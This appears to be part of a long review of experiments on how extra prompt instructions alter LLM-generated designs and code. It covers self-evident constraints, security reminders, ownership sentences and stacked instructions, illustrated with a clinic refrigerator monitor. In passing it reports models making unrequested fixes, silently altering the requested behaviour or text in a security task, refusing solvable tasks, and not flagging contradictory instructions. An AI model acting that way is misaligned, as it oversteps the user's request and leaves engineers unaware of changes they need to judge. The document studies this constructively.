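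Two of the models that Qi and colleagues tested vary in this way on other tasks. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on a mathematics competition with different hardware and batch sizes, and the model always chose the highest-scoring token. The standard deviation of its accuracy was as high as 9%. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini judged the same material repeatedly, and 7.9% of its verdicts flipped even at temperature 0.

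Perfect repeatability wouldn't fix the problem either. A model might solve a borderline task only because the original wording happened to suit it, and even a meaningless change to the prompt could then make it fail. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) reports something similar for multiple-choice questions. When the options were reordered, the answers that changed were mostly those where the model's two leading options had been close in probability.

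A fair baseline therefore needs harmless edits as well as plain repeats. Qi and colleagues provide a partial one, since they also paraphrased the mathematics problems to make them longer without adding constraints. Six open-weight models kept between 92.6% and 97.9% of their successes on these longer versions. The average was 94.6%, compared with 89.4% for the same models with five constraints, so about half of the loss seen with five constraints also occurred without any.

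There is no such baseline for code, but the single-constraint results limit how much of the loss could be due to chance. With only a constraint on structure, the smaller models kept 87.4% of their successes. Unless that constraint helped them, repeating the prompt without it would have preserved at least as many. In that case, chance could account for at most 12.6 points of the 36-point loss with five constraints, or about a third. By the same reasoning, chance could explain up to about three-quarters of the loss in mathematics and in multi-fact questions.

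The original answers also did not satisfy every constraint. People checked 200 constraints and found that the original answers satisfied 195. If mistakes are independent and equally likely for every constraint, about 12% of prompts with five constraints contain at least one that the original answer did not satisfy.

The lack of repeats also weakens a comparison of training methods. Among three 32-billion-parameter models built on the same base, the one trained by reinforcement learning (rewards for correct answers) kept 95.8% of its successes in mathematics. The two trained to imitate direct answers and long written reasoning kept 92.8% and 92.2%, respectively. Other model families showed a similar pattern. Qi and colleagues cautiously suggest that reinforcement learning may make models more robust, but a model with fewer borderline successes would also score higher.

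### Counting the gains as well as the losses

SustainScore can only record losses, since it excludes every task the model failed at first. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, show how much this can matter. They asked models to present their answers in a format such as JSON, a standard way of laying out data for software. In six open-weight models, 24.1% of the answers that had been correct without a format became wrong with one, but average accuracy fell only from 61.5% to 57.3%. If both figures cover the same answers, the models lost about 15 percentage points on questions they had answered correctly and gained about 11 on questions they had failed. A SustainScore would have been about 76% and would not have reflected the gains. However, an engineer who already has a good design has more reason to care about the losses.

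*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) avoided the selection problem by comparing accuracy on all tasks, whether or not the model had solved them before. Adding a formatting instruction lowered three models' accuracy by 3 to 11 percentage points on arithmetic word problems and by 6 to 10 on MMLU. Accuracy on simple factual questions changed by less than one point. However, the instructions were not self-evident (some required a particular closing phrase or only capital letters), and the prompts ended with a reminder to follow them. The results support the idea that an instruction about form can affect content, but not that a redundant instruction does.

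Newer models may have less trouble. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost almost no accuracy on average when Lee and colleagues asked for a format in the prompt, and sometimes did better. However, GPT-5.4 nano did much worse when software also forced its output into formats other than JSON. Nobody appears to have repeated the SustainScore test on models released in late 2026, so its percentages may not apply to them.

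### Does attention explain the failures?

When a language model computes the next token, it gives different weights, called attention, to the earlier tokens. Qi and colleagues measured whether attention to the constraints was higher in failed answers.

At each step, the researchers found the smallest set of tokens that together received half of the attention. They divided the constraints' share of that set by the constraints' share of all the text so far. Suppose constraints make up 100 of the 1,000 tokens so far (10%) and 8 of the 40 tokens in the high-attention set (20%). The score is then 2. They averaged the scores over the last four layers of each model.

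Across seven models on mathematics problems, failed answers had higher scores for attention to constraints than successful ones in most stages, and the gap widened toward the end. Qi and colleagues suggest that too much attention to constraints may interfere with reasoning.

The measurements don't establish that the extra attention causes the failures. A difficult problem could cause both, or a model that has already made a mistake could return to the instructions. The score also tends to rise with length. If constraints continued to supply 20% of the high-attention tokens while the text doubled in length, their share of all tokens would halve and the score would double. If failed answers were longer than successful ones, that alone could produce part of the gap in scores.

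Researchers have disagreed for years about whether attention explains a model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that very different patterns of attention could lead to the same prediction in earlier language systems. More recent results also count against a simple link:

- *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined instructions not to use a particular word. In the cases where models were most likely to fail, the forbidden word in the instruction received 1.1% of the attention in failures and 1.2% in successes.
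- *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) inserted different messages into a model's context. A scrambled message received the most attention but had no effect on behavior. The comparison used only 36 cases.

Changing the attention and observing the effect is a better test. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, increased the attention to punctuation and common words such as "the" by 16–24%. This had no effect on two models, mixed effects on a third and possibly a harmful effect on the fourth. None of the models had more than about 3 billion parameters, and the tokens were not instructions. By contrast, *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) describes methods that make models follow instructions better by increasing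 the attention to those instructions, so attention can affect behavior in some cases.

Qi and colleagues could test their explanation by reducing the model's attention to the constraints in failed runs and checking whether the correct answers return. They would also need to reduce attention to other text by the same amount, because any disturbance might change a borderline answer.

### From answers to parts lists

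The experiment is a reason for engineers to check a design again after adding an instruction that looks redundant, but it doesn't measure how often components disappear. Its tests required one correct number, one short answer or a program that passed every check, while many different parts lists can satisfy a specification. For example, a program can fail because a function has the wrong name, but a buzzer still works if the parts list gives its battery an unusual name.

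Most of the constraints also concerned the form of the answer. The constraints on method, such as "compare the interval boundaries", came closest to describing a design's content, and they were among the mildest. Instructions about length deserve more suspicion, because a constraint that one correct answer already satisfies can still rule out other correct answers to the same prompt. Suppose the engineer notices that a good design has 12 components and adds "Use no more than 12 components". Another good design might need 13, and the limit would force the model to merge two parts or drop one.

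"Include a temperature sensor" could still affect the other parts, even though it doesn't restrict them in this way. A model might treat the named part as more important than the unnamed ones, or the instruction might make a simpler kind of monitor more likely. Both are guesses. The instruction could also help by making the model more likely to list every part.

Experiments with coding agents are closer to multi-part work. Many developers give agents a context file that describes a software project and how to work on it, and some of its contents are already evident from the code. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested such files with four agents and found no statistically significant effect on success, although the files consistently increased the cost and the number of steps. The paper recommends including only instructions that add to what the code already shows. These results are mildly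 reassuring, but they may not apply to a model that writes a parts list in one attempt, because agents can repair their mistakes and such a model cannot.

### A version of the test for components

An engineer could test a self-evident constraint on the refrigerator monitor as follows.

1. Generate 20 designs from the original specification. Choose a complete design and find a feature that it shares with all the others, such as the temperature sensor. A feature of only one design might restrict the model's later choices.
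2. Prepare four prompts: the original, a paraphrase, the original with an irrelevant sentence ("The clinic's front door is blue"), and the original with "Include a temperature sensor".
3. Set the first 20 designs aside and generate a fresh batch from each of the four prompts. No design gets into the comparison because it was good.
4. Compare the inclusion rates of all parts except the temperature sensor, and the share of designs in each batch that meet the whole specification.
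5. Repeat the experiment with other specifications and other true statements.

If the battery is missing more often only in the batch with the sensor instruction, the self-evident constraint is the likely cause. If the irrelevant sentence has the same effect, any added text may be enough to cause the omission. If the battery is missing equally often from all four batches, the difference the engineer noticed is run-to-run variation.

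The number of runs matters more here than in a test that averages over many tasks. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) used a good basic plan, running every task under each of three conditions, but it ran each combination only three times. If a part is missing from 10% of a prompt's designs, there is a 73% chance that all three runs will include it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) repeated evaluations of coding agents ten times and warns that a gain of 3 percentage points in a single run could be pure chance.

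Suppose 90% of the designs from the original prompt are complete. The engineer then needs about 200 designs from each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 80%, at the usual significance threshold of 0.05. About 60 from each would be enough to detect a fall to 70%.

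## What reminders about security and code ownership change

If the engineer adds "Remember that the monitor must be secure" to the refrigerator monitor's specification, the model has to infer which parts would help secure it, a step that a self-evident constraint would not require.

The model might add a chip that stores encryption keys, since texts about secure devices often mention one. It might also drop the cellular modem, because a device with no network connection is harder to attack, even if the clinic asked for text messages. Or the design might stay the same, either because it was already secure or because the word "secure" doesn't make any particular part much more likely.

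Experiments with web software have found that reminders can improve security, reduce functionality or have no effect. Most measured whether the software passed tests, and only a few looked at which parts it contained.

### BaxBench and its three prompts

*BAXBENCH* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models write backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server and handle users' requests. It has 28 scenarios, such as a calculator, a message board and a store for credit card numbers. Models write each one in 14 programming frameworks, which makes 392 tasks.

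Functional tests send ordinary requests to the finished application and check the replies. Security experts also wrote exploits, which attack the running application or search its files for unprotected passwords. An application counts as secure if no exploit succeeds.

The researchers compared three prompts:

- one with no mention of security
- one with a generic reminder to follow security best practices
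- one with a detailed reminder that covers every weakness the researchers associated with the scenario

The detailed reminder is more like a list of new requirements than a reminder. The researchers call it unrealistic, because a developer could rarely foresee all those weaknesses, and they used it to estimate the most that prompting could achieve.

With no reminder, OpenAI's o1 had the highest share of working programs, about 60%, and o3-mini had the highest share that were both working and secure, at 35%. The generic reminder considerably raised the share of working and secure programs for the three reasoning models (o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1), but the other models showed no significant gain. The detailed reminder gave every model its highest share of working and secure programs but generally reduced the number that worked.

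Vero and colleagues conclude that strong reasoning is crucial for anticipating security problems. This is plausible because a model that reasons first can turn "be secure" into a list of specific risks. But their comparison, which used models that are now old, can't isolate the effect of reasoning because the reasoning models also differed from the others in training and general ability.

Exact figures for a newer model show the same pattern. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) gives BaxBench's published results for Claude Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, which lets the model reason before it answers. The last column of the table below is the third column divided by the second.

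| Prompt | Working programs | Working and secure programs | Secure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 86.2% | 56.1% | 65% |
| Generic reminder | 84.7% | 66.1% | 78% |
| Detailed reminder | 80.9% | 68.6% | 85% |

The generic reminder achieved about four-fifths of the detailed reminder's gain. Functionality fell by the equivalent of 6 programs out of 392 with the generic reminder, which could easily be chance, and by the equivalent of 21 with the detailed one.

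These test scores don't show whether the model added parts, replaced them or used the same ones more carefully. In the calculator scenario, the simplest design passes the user's text directly to the programming language to evaluate, so an attacker can send a harmful program instead of a sum. To be secure, the design has to change so that it checks the text first. Across all scenarios, secure programs were about 6% longer than exploitable ones, and secure calculators were 15% longer.

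### Supplying the requirements instead

In October 2026, Farinha used the same 28 scenarios to test a more practical alternative to the detailed reminder. Software selected security requirements for each task from a manual Farinha had written, using only the task's description and no information about the exploits.

Farinha tried this in three settings. In the first, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote each application in a single response, after another model had filtered the selected requirements. In the other two, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.7 fetched the requirements itself and wrote the application, using the Python framework FastAPI in one setting and Flask in the other. In each setting, Farinha also tested BaxBench's prompt with no reminder (the baseline) and with its detailed reminder (the curated prompt), but not with the generic reminder.

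Each row of the table covers 28 programs. The last column counts those for which at least one security test ended without a result.

| Setting | Prompt | Working | Working and secure | Security tests incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single response, FastAPI | Baseline | 26 | 17 | 5 |
| | Supplied requirements | 21 | 18 | 10 |
| | Curated prompt | 27 | 23 | 7 |
| Agent, FastAPI | Baseline | 23 | 16 | 6 |
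| | Supplied requirements | 18 | 15 | 11 |
| | Curated prompt | 22 | 20 | 8 |
| Agent, Flask | Baseline | 24 | 18 | 5 |
| | Supplied requirements | 19 | 16 | 10 |
| | Curated prompt | 18 | 15 | 10 |

Farinha emphasizes that in the first setting, the share of working programs that were secure rose from 65% with the baseline to 86% with the supplied requirements, but the number of programs that were both working and secure rose only from 17 to 18. The share rose mainly because fewer programs were working but insecure, in some cases because they had stopped working. In both agent settings, the share rose even though the number of working and secure programs fell.

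A fairer comparison considers only security, whether or not the programs worked. In the first setting, there were 17 scenarios where every security test ran to completion on both the baseline program and the one with supplied requirements. The two programs differed in security in four of these, and each time the baseline program was the insecure one. That favors the requirements, but if they made no difference, all four scenarios would still favor the same program one time in eight.

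The incomplete tests add more uncertainty. Programs written with the supplied requirements often rejected the inputs that the exploits needed, so nobody knows whether the exploits would otherwise have worked. Some programs with incomplete tests still count as secure. With supplied requirements in the first setting, 18 programs completed every security test and exploits succeeded against three of them, leaving 15. The table lists 18 programs as working and secure, so at least three of those had an incomplete test. The same calculation gives at least three of the 17 for the baseline and at least six of the 23 for the curated prompt.

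### Lost functions and added parts

Farinha examined the six scenarios in the first setting where the baseline program worked and the one with supplied requirements didn't. Four of the failures came from stricter behavior:

- One application refused to start because the secret key that BaxBench provided had only 11 characters.
- One required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used "pass1".
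- One rejected a request that didn't state what type of content it contained.
- One rejected a login request that contained an unexpected field.

The other two were ordinary mistakes. One program rejected every valid calculation, and the other relied on a software library that wasn't installed.

The login failure shows how a sensible precaution can break a working part. The specification gave the login request two fields, an email address and a password, and the supplied requirements called for rejecting any others. BaxBench's functional test also sent the user's name, so the application refused a valid user. One of the three security tests tried to log in the same way and ended without a result. The baseline program also had a login component, but it accepted the extra field, and no exploit succeeded against the program.

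Other changes did involve new parts. Farinha searched all 84 programs from the first setting for security measures that BaxBench doesn't test.

| Security measure | Baseline | Supplied requirements | Curated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on requests or resources | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| General error handler | 0 | 25 | 1 |
| Public technical documentation switched off | 0 | 21 | 0 |
| Length limits on input fields | 0 | 25 | 9 |
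| Protection of sensitive data in logs | 1 | 16 | 7 |
| Lockout after failed logins | 0 | 5 | 0 |

An engineer could reasonably count a request limiter, an error handler or a login lockout as a component. Length limits and hidden documentation are closer to changes in how existing parts behave. The search showed that the measures were present but did not establish that they worked.

This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that text about security can change the list of components, but it doesn't show that a reminder would. In the login task, for example, the supplied text included an explicit instruction to add length limits, so a model that added them was following that instruction. Nobody appears to have made the same count for programs written with BaxBench's generic reminder.

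Omissions from the supplied text mattered too. In one scenario, an attacker could overload the application with a specially written search pattern. None of the 41 requirements the software returned for that scenario covered this attack, and the resulting program failed the test, as did the baseline program. The program generated from the curated prompt, which named the weakness, passed.

Farinha later reran the agents' programs with longer passwords, longer secret keys and realistic card numbers in the tests. With FastAPI, 20 programs written with supplied requirements were working and secure, compared with 17 for the baseline. With Flask, both groups had 19. This suggests that the original tests penalized some reasonable precautions. However, Farinha chose the new values after seeing the results, and wrote the manual being tested. Every comparison used one program per scenario and prompt,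 so some of the differences may be run-to-run variation.

Test scores can also miss a new safeguard. In a separate experiment with 59 short Python tasks, one task asked for a function that calculates Fibonacci numbers. The model added an upper limit on the input only when it had the supplied requirements. Without the limit, a huge input kept the function running until the test software stopped it after a minute. The language model that judged the results passed both versions.

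Across the 59 tasks, the number of programs that passed every security test rose from 26 to 46, while the number that passed every functional test fell from 25 to 20. The number that passed both sets of tests rose from 12 to 18, but that increase is not statistically significant.

### General requests and specific risks

A generic reminder may have little effect because it doesn't identify the risk that matters for the task. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this explanation with BRACE, a three-step method.

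1. A model reads the task and lists security weaknesses that a program for it might have.
2. Software checks the list against a public catalog of weaknesses and adds standard descriptions and advice.
3. The model that writes the program receives the task together with this text.

Like Farinha's method, BRACE approximates BaxBench's detailed reminder without knowledge of the exploits. The researchers tested Gemma 4 31B on BaxBench tasks in three programming languages and compared BRACE with the plain task and with a general request for secure code.

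| Language | Working programs: plain task, general request, BRACE | Working and secure programs: plain task, general request, BRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 73.2%, 70.5%, 67.0% | 36.6%, 42.0%, 43.8% |
| JavaScript | 59.8%, 54.5%, 51.8% | 34.8%, 34.8%, 35.7% |
| Go | 64.3%, 70.2%, 69.0% | 28.6%, 34.5%, 48.8% |
| All three | 65.9%, 64.6%, 62.0% | 33.8%, 37.3%, 42.2% |

Overall, naming specific risks improved security more than a general request did, but it also reduced the number of working programs more. The effects varied by language. In JavaScript, the general request lowered the share of working programs by about 5 percentage points and didn't increase the share that were both working and secure. In Go, either addition raised the share of working programs. Xu and colleagues report one attempt per task, so small differences between languages may not be repeatable. Like BaxBench's own results,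 these scores don't show which parts changed.

On another benchmark, CWEval, the researchers had models attempt each of 119 programming tasks ten times and measured the share of tasks with at least one program that was both working and secure. Across six models, this share averaged 49.7% with the plain task, 61.9% with a general request and 69.6% with BRACE. The share of tasks with at least one working program, secure or not, fell slightly with BRACE, from 81.1% to 78.9%. Gemma 3 12B, which has no separate reasoning mode, improved from 39.5% to 48.7% with the general request. This suggests that models without a reasoning mode can also benefit from such a request, although Gemma 3 4B didn't improve.

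Xu and colleagues argue that models already have much of the necessary security knowledge and that a prompt can make them apply it. Their best evidence comes from a test in which they replaced BRACE's predicted weaknesses with random ones from the same catalog. Four models wrote safe programs 91.2% of the time with the predicted weaknesses, 44.2% with the random ones, and 33.9% with a general request. The content of the added text therefore mattered much more than the presence of security vocabulary. When given only the names of the relevant weaknesses, without advice, the models still wrote safe programs 88.0% of the time.

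Newer commercial models responded much better to a general request. Across six of them, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the average share of safe programs rose from 21.8% to 84.3% with the general request and to 95.4% with BRACE. These percentages measure only security, and a small language model classified the programs. The classifier was right on 84% of a sample of 142 generated programs that people had also checked.

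Some tasks in this test also explicitly asked for unsafe code, which makes the low starting point less surprising. One asked for a program that stores the text "This is a long string" in a space for 20 characters, copies it into a space for 10 with an unsafe function, and prints the copy. The text doesn't fit in either space. With BRACE, a model replaced the copying function with a safer one and shortened the text, which changed both a part and the behavior the user had asked for. The replacement was sensible, but a user who saw only a security score wouldn't know that the text was different.

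### Telling the model that it owns the code

Sentences about code ownership can also change a program's structure. If a coding agent duplicates existing code instead of merging it, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* advises developers to say in the prompt who owns the code. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the guide's test results. When the prompt didn't mention ownership, or presented the code as someone else's, the model tended to add to the existing structure even if that duplicated code.

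Anthropic then added a sentence that called the model the code's "owner and long-term maintainer" and left the design up to it. On small coding tasks, the model merged duplicated code into one shared function in under 10% of runs without the sentence and about 75% with it. Even with only 20 runs of each prompt, a gap this large would almost never occur by chance.

This changes the components, because several functions become one. The program may still do exactly the same thing, but the consolidation rate doesn't measure whether it does. The model also sometimes made related fixes that nobody had asked for.

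The sentence states who owns the code and gives permission to change the design. It also implies that someone will have to maintain the code for years, which is a reason to remove duplication. The comparison can't show which of these had the effect, so an engineer who wrote only "This is your code" might get a weaker response.

An instruction can also push a model the other way. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, that earlier model sometimes fixed nearby code or saved more test files than a task needed. An instruction to leave out these extras reduced them substantially, with no measurable change in task success. A team that looked only at success rates wouldn't have noticed the difference in files.

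The same caution applies to instructions that seem to have no effect. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of the standing instructions in its coding agent, Claude Code, for its newest models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The agent could still have started to structure its programs differently while passing the same tests.

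### When a changed design is the right response

One could object that a reminder changes the meaning of a request, because people usually stress an aim when it matters to them. A specification often leaves trade-offs open, such as whether security is worth some inconvenience to users. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* describes how the model has to fill gaps in a request with its best guess of what the user wants. A reminder is evidence about what the user wants, so it should change some of those guesses.

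Many of the design changes in these experiments are defensible responses to the changed prompts. A calculator that evaluates any text and one that checks the text first can both meet the same functional specification, but a reminder about security is a reason to prefer the one that checks. A programmer making a small change to someone else's code has good reason to leave its structure alone, while a long-term maintainer has good reason to improve it. A model that ignored these differences would produce designs that varied less between prompts but were worse.

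However, a priority helps a designer choose among designs that meet the specification. It doesn't cancel a stated requirement. Security doesn't excuse the program that rejected every valid calculation, because the program no longer worked as a calculator. It also wouldn't excuse a refrigerator monitor that lost its modem after a security reminder, if the clinic had asked for text messages.

Farinha's password example is harder to judge. The specification didn't give a minimum length, so requiring eight characters was a reasonable choice for a model that had received security requirements. But if the application's existing users have shorter passwords, the new rule could lock them out. The engineer would need to know about the rule to decide whether to accept that risk.

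A reminder is also less informative if it appears in every prompt. If a company adds "follow security best practices" to all its prompts, the sentence is almost no evidence of how much security matters in a particular project, but the model may still respond as if the engineer had chosen it for that project.

A reminder about ownership could cause a similar problem in hardware, although none of these experiments tested this. If the refrigerator monitor has two temperature sensors so that one can take over when the other fails, a model responsible for simplifying the design might mistake them for duplication and remove one. The engineer's sentence would be a reason to merge parts that repeat each other by accident, but not parts included as backups.

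The BaxBench experiments did not test an irrelevant sentence in place of the reminder, so some of the functional losses could have come from the extra text itself. Adding such a sentence, as in the test for self-evident constraints, would show whether a function was lost because of the stated priority. Xu and colleagues made a similar comparison when they supplied random weaknesses, but they used it to measure safety.

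## How instructions interfere as they accumulate over revisions

After a few weeks of revisions, the prompt for the refrigerator monitor may contain 20 instructions. The clinic has asked for text messages, a humidity reading and a lower price, and a reviewer has asked for a fuse. The engineer has also added a correction after each disappointing design, such as "Do not remove the battery".

Suppose a prompt contains 20 instructions and the model follows each one in 97% of runs, independently of the others. The chance that it follows all 20 is 0.97^20, or about 54%. Nearly half of the designs would break at least one instruction, although an engineer who checked any single instruction would find it reliable.

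| Number of instructions | All followed, if each is followed 97% of the time | All followed, if each is followed 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 99% |
| 5 | 86% | 95% |
| 10 | 74% | 90% |
| 20 | 54% | 82% |
| 40 | 30% | 67% |

The result depends heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. If they all fell in the same runs, the model would follow all 20 instructions in 97% of runs. If no run had more than one failure, 60% of runs would have one, and the model would follow every instruction in only 40%. The calculation also assumes that each instruction's rate stays at 97% as the prompt grows, but two studies from August 2026 suggest that it doesn't.

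### Up to 12 constraints in one prompt

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, asked 15 models to write short texts that had to satisfy between one and 12 constraints. One prompt called for an essay on renewable energy in three paragraphs, with no letter "e", no word longer than eight letters, and the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Software drew the constraints from 36 types and rejected combinations it could identify as impossible. Vasileva used fixed rules rather than a model judge to check whether each answer complied.

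Models satisfied a single constraint about 72% of the time on average, and each further constraint reduced the average share satisfied to about 92% of its previous value. With eight constraints, models satisfied 41% of them on average but all eight in only 5.7% of tests. The table shows how much models differed. Its last column gives the largest number of constraints each model satisfied together in at least half of the tests.

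| Model | Satisfied with 1 constraint | With 4 | With 8 | With 12 | Most satisfied together at least half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 91% | 80% | 53% | 6 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 79% | 84% | 66% | 37% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 60% | 30% | 18% | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 28% | 12% | 12% | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62% | 52% | 43% | 37% | 1 |

Vasileva concludes that reliable instruction following, meaning success half the time, breaks down beyond five or six constraints, but this describes only the two best models. Twelve of the 15 models fell below a 50% success rate with three constraints or fewer. Vasileva estimates that most models can handle one or two constraints at a 90% success rate.

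GPT-5.5's lower success rate on each constraint reduces its chance of satisfying all eight more than multiplying the rates does. If it had kept satisfying 98.4% of constraints, it would have satisfied all eight about 88% of the time. At 80.2%, the same calculation gives 17%.

Constraints that depend on the whole text failed first. Success rates for structural constraints, such as the number of sentences or paragraphs, fell about twice as fast relative to their starting levels as those for vocabulary constraints. Overall, models avoided a forbidden word 90% of the time but wrote the right number of sentences only 54% of the time. In a technical design, "include a fuse" is more like a vocabulary constraint because the model can satisfy it in one place, while "the parts must cost less than $80 in total" is more like a sentence count because every part affects it. If designs follow the same pattern,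 models given long prompts will include named parts more reliably than they meet limits on the whole system, though nobody appears to have tested this.

Some of the failures had little to do with keeping track of instructions. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when Vasileva let it write up to 16,384 tokens instead of 4,096. When GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro failed a solvable task, they refused to answer about half the time. The constraints were also deliberately artificial, and few engineers would apply one such as avoiding the letter "e" to a parts list.

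When models had five tries at each task, or a chance to correct their answer, they typically managed one or two more constraints. Asking them to plan first made no consistent difference. Five tries produced only about two-fifths of the improvement expected if the attempts had been independent, because models tended to fail the same tasks each time.

### Were the failures independent?

Vasileva describes the failures as nearly independent. Among 601 pairs of constraints, the average correlation between failing one and failing the other was 0.07, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always fail together. The strongest correlations were between constraints that depended on the same feature. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences also failed an acrostic that needed one sentence per letter. Similarly, a monitor design without the battery would fail every requirement about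 power cuts.

The results for GPT-5.5 suggest that its failures tended to occur in the same tests. With six constraints, it satisfied 85.8% of them on average. If the failures were independent and equally likely, it would have satisfied all six in about 40% of tests, but it did so in at least half.

A weak correlation also doesn't rule out interference. Suppose that adding a price limit to the prompt always made the model drop a required door sensor. The sensor would then be missing whether or not the design met the limit, so the two results would show no correlation. To find this kind of interference, researchers have to compare how often the model includes the sensor when the prompt sets a price limit and when it doesn't.

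### Stacking 20 instructions

In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) made that comparison for every pair of 22 instructions on matters such as length, format, required headings and forbidden words. They then combined up to 20 of the instructions at random in prompts that asked three models for advice. This table gives the average share of instructions each model followed.

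| Model | 1 instruction | 5 instructions | 16 instructions | 20 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 83% | 62% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 82% | 54% | 43% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96% | 85% | 26% | 20% |

The models also followed a much smaller share of the instructions in long stacks on mathematics and programming tasks, but their ranking changed. With 20 instructions on programming tasks, GPT-5-mini followed 44% and Sonnet followed 45%.

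Anand and Chattaraj, unlike Vasileva, did not screen out impossible combinations, because real prompts aren't screened. In 15 of the 231 pairs, the two instructions contradict each other, such as a maximum of 50 words and a minimum of 150. Nine of the 15 include an instruction to reply in JSON, which rules out features such as bulleted lists and section headings. We can work out from the published list of impossible pairs that even a perfect answer to a typical stack of 20 instructions could follow only 16 or 17. Sonnet's 60% should therefore be compared with a maximum of a little over 80%.

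Other pairs were possible to satisfy together, but the model didn't manage it. Sonnet always followed "exactly five bullet points" alone and always followed an instruction to add a section of assumptions alone, but it never followed both together. It presumably listed the assumptions as extra bullets, although a numbered list would have satisfied both instructions. For Sonnet, 26 of the 216 possible pairs failed together significantly more often than their separate rates predicted. (That is 12%, but the paper's confidence interval runs from 4.6% to 11.6% and so excludes its own estimate. The exact share is uncertain.)

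Instructions can also help each other. Sonnet had about as many pairs of instructions that succeeded more often than expected as pairs that conflicted. An instruction to name sources worked better alongside some required sections, perhaps because those sections gave the model somewhere to put the names. Similarly, asking for a button to test the battery might make the model more likely to include the battery.

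Compliance with format and length instructions fell most, and compliance with vocabulary instructions fell least, which matches Vasileva's results. The outputs also gave no indication of the violations. In one example, GPT-5-mini replied in JSON as instructed, which broke four of the other seven instructions.

### The instruction compiler

Anand and Chattaraj tried to recover some of the lost compliance by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each stack of instructions before another model, or Sonnet itself, used it. They call this step an instruction compiler. They prompted Sonnet to group the instructions by type, merge those that overlapped, state which should take priority in a conflict, and present the result as a numbered checklist. An engineer would need to run the compiler only once for each stack.

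In stacks of eight to 20 instructions, the compiler raised the share that GPT-5-mini followed by an average of 11.0 percentage points and the share that Gemini 2.5 Flash followed by 3.3. Sonnet's share fell by 1.2 points, which could easily be chance. With 20 instructions, Sonnet's share fell from 62.7% to 56.0%, but the statistical evidence for that drop is marginal. A smaller test of nine models showed a similar pattern, with Claude Haiku gaining 9 points and Claude Opus losing 2.

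Anand and Chattaraj suggest that a strong model already works out how the instructions fit together, so the checklist adds little. That is plausible, but they didn't examine how the models processed the prompts. They also compared the compiler only with the raw stack and mechanically altered versions of it, so a well-organized human-written prompt might have done as well or better.

One of those altered versions sorted the same 20 instructions by category without rewording them. Sonnet, the strongest of the three models, followed 50.1% of them, compared with 62.7% in the original order, a drop of about two or three instructions per answer. Tidying a prompt by grouping its requirements under headings can therefore make a model follow fewer of them.

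The compiler's notes on priority are a risk for engineering because they could settle conflicts that the engineer should decide, or at least see. For example, if a price limit conflicts with the backup battery, a note could lead the designing model to put the price first.

### When a new instruction contradicts an old one

Contradictions often enter a specification one revision at a time. For example, an engineer first writes that a monitor must send text messages. Months later, someone adds that it must contain no radio transmitters, because they might interfere with medical equipment. Each instruction is reasonable, but a cellular modem, which could send the messages, contains a radio transmitter.

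*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this situation with 100 writing tasks, such as emails and plans. Each task had several compatible constraints, and the researchers added others that contradicted them. For example, an email might have to contain exactly five sentences and also at least ten.

Adding a contradictory constraint made models much less likely to satisfy the original one. Models were more likely to follow whichever of the two came later in the prompt, whether that was the new constraint or the original, although the tests of position covered only three kinds of conflict. This suggests a risk in the common habit of adding corrections at the end of a prompt, since a late instruction may override an early one that the engineer still wants.

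Position seems to matter less when instructions are compatible. Vasileva shuffled the constraints in every prompt and found almost no relation between a constraint's position and whether the model followed it. But sorting the list affected Sonnet's results, so the order of a whole list can still matter, at least when instructions in it conflict.

Models could often recognize a contradiction when asked to look for one, but they seldom mentioned it otherwise. With one or two conflicts in the prompt, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them in 97.5% of cases. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mentioned conflicts most often, but still in only 45% of cases. When the prompt told GPT-4o to check for conflicts, it asked for clarification in 96% of the cases with a conflict, but also in 40% of the cases without one.

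These writing tasks contained blatant contradictions. Conflicts between technical requirements are often less obvious. For example, someone may need to calculate a battery's size to discover that it won't fit the enclosure. He and colleagues found that models were generally worse at detecting conflicts between different kinds of constraint, such as a keyword and a phrase, than between constraints of the same kind.

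### Three ways to revise a design

The experiments so far in this section put every instruction into a single prompt, and the SustainScore experiments added constraints to a prompt and started again. Both apply most directly to an engineer who revises the specification and then regenerates the whole design in a new conversation. The model doesn't see the earlier design, so any part can change.

An engineer can instead continue the conversation by typing "It must also record humidity" below the last design. The model receives the earlier requests and its earlier designs along with the new request. If it rewrites the whole parts list, it can still leave out a part that nobody mentioned.

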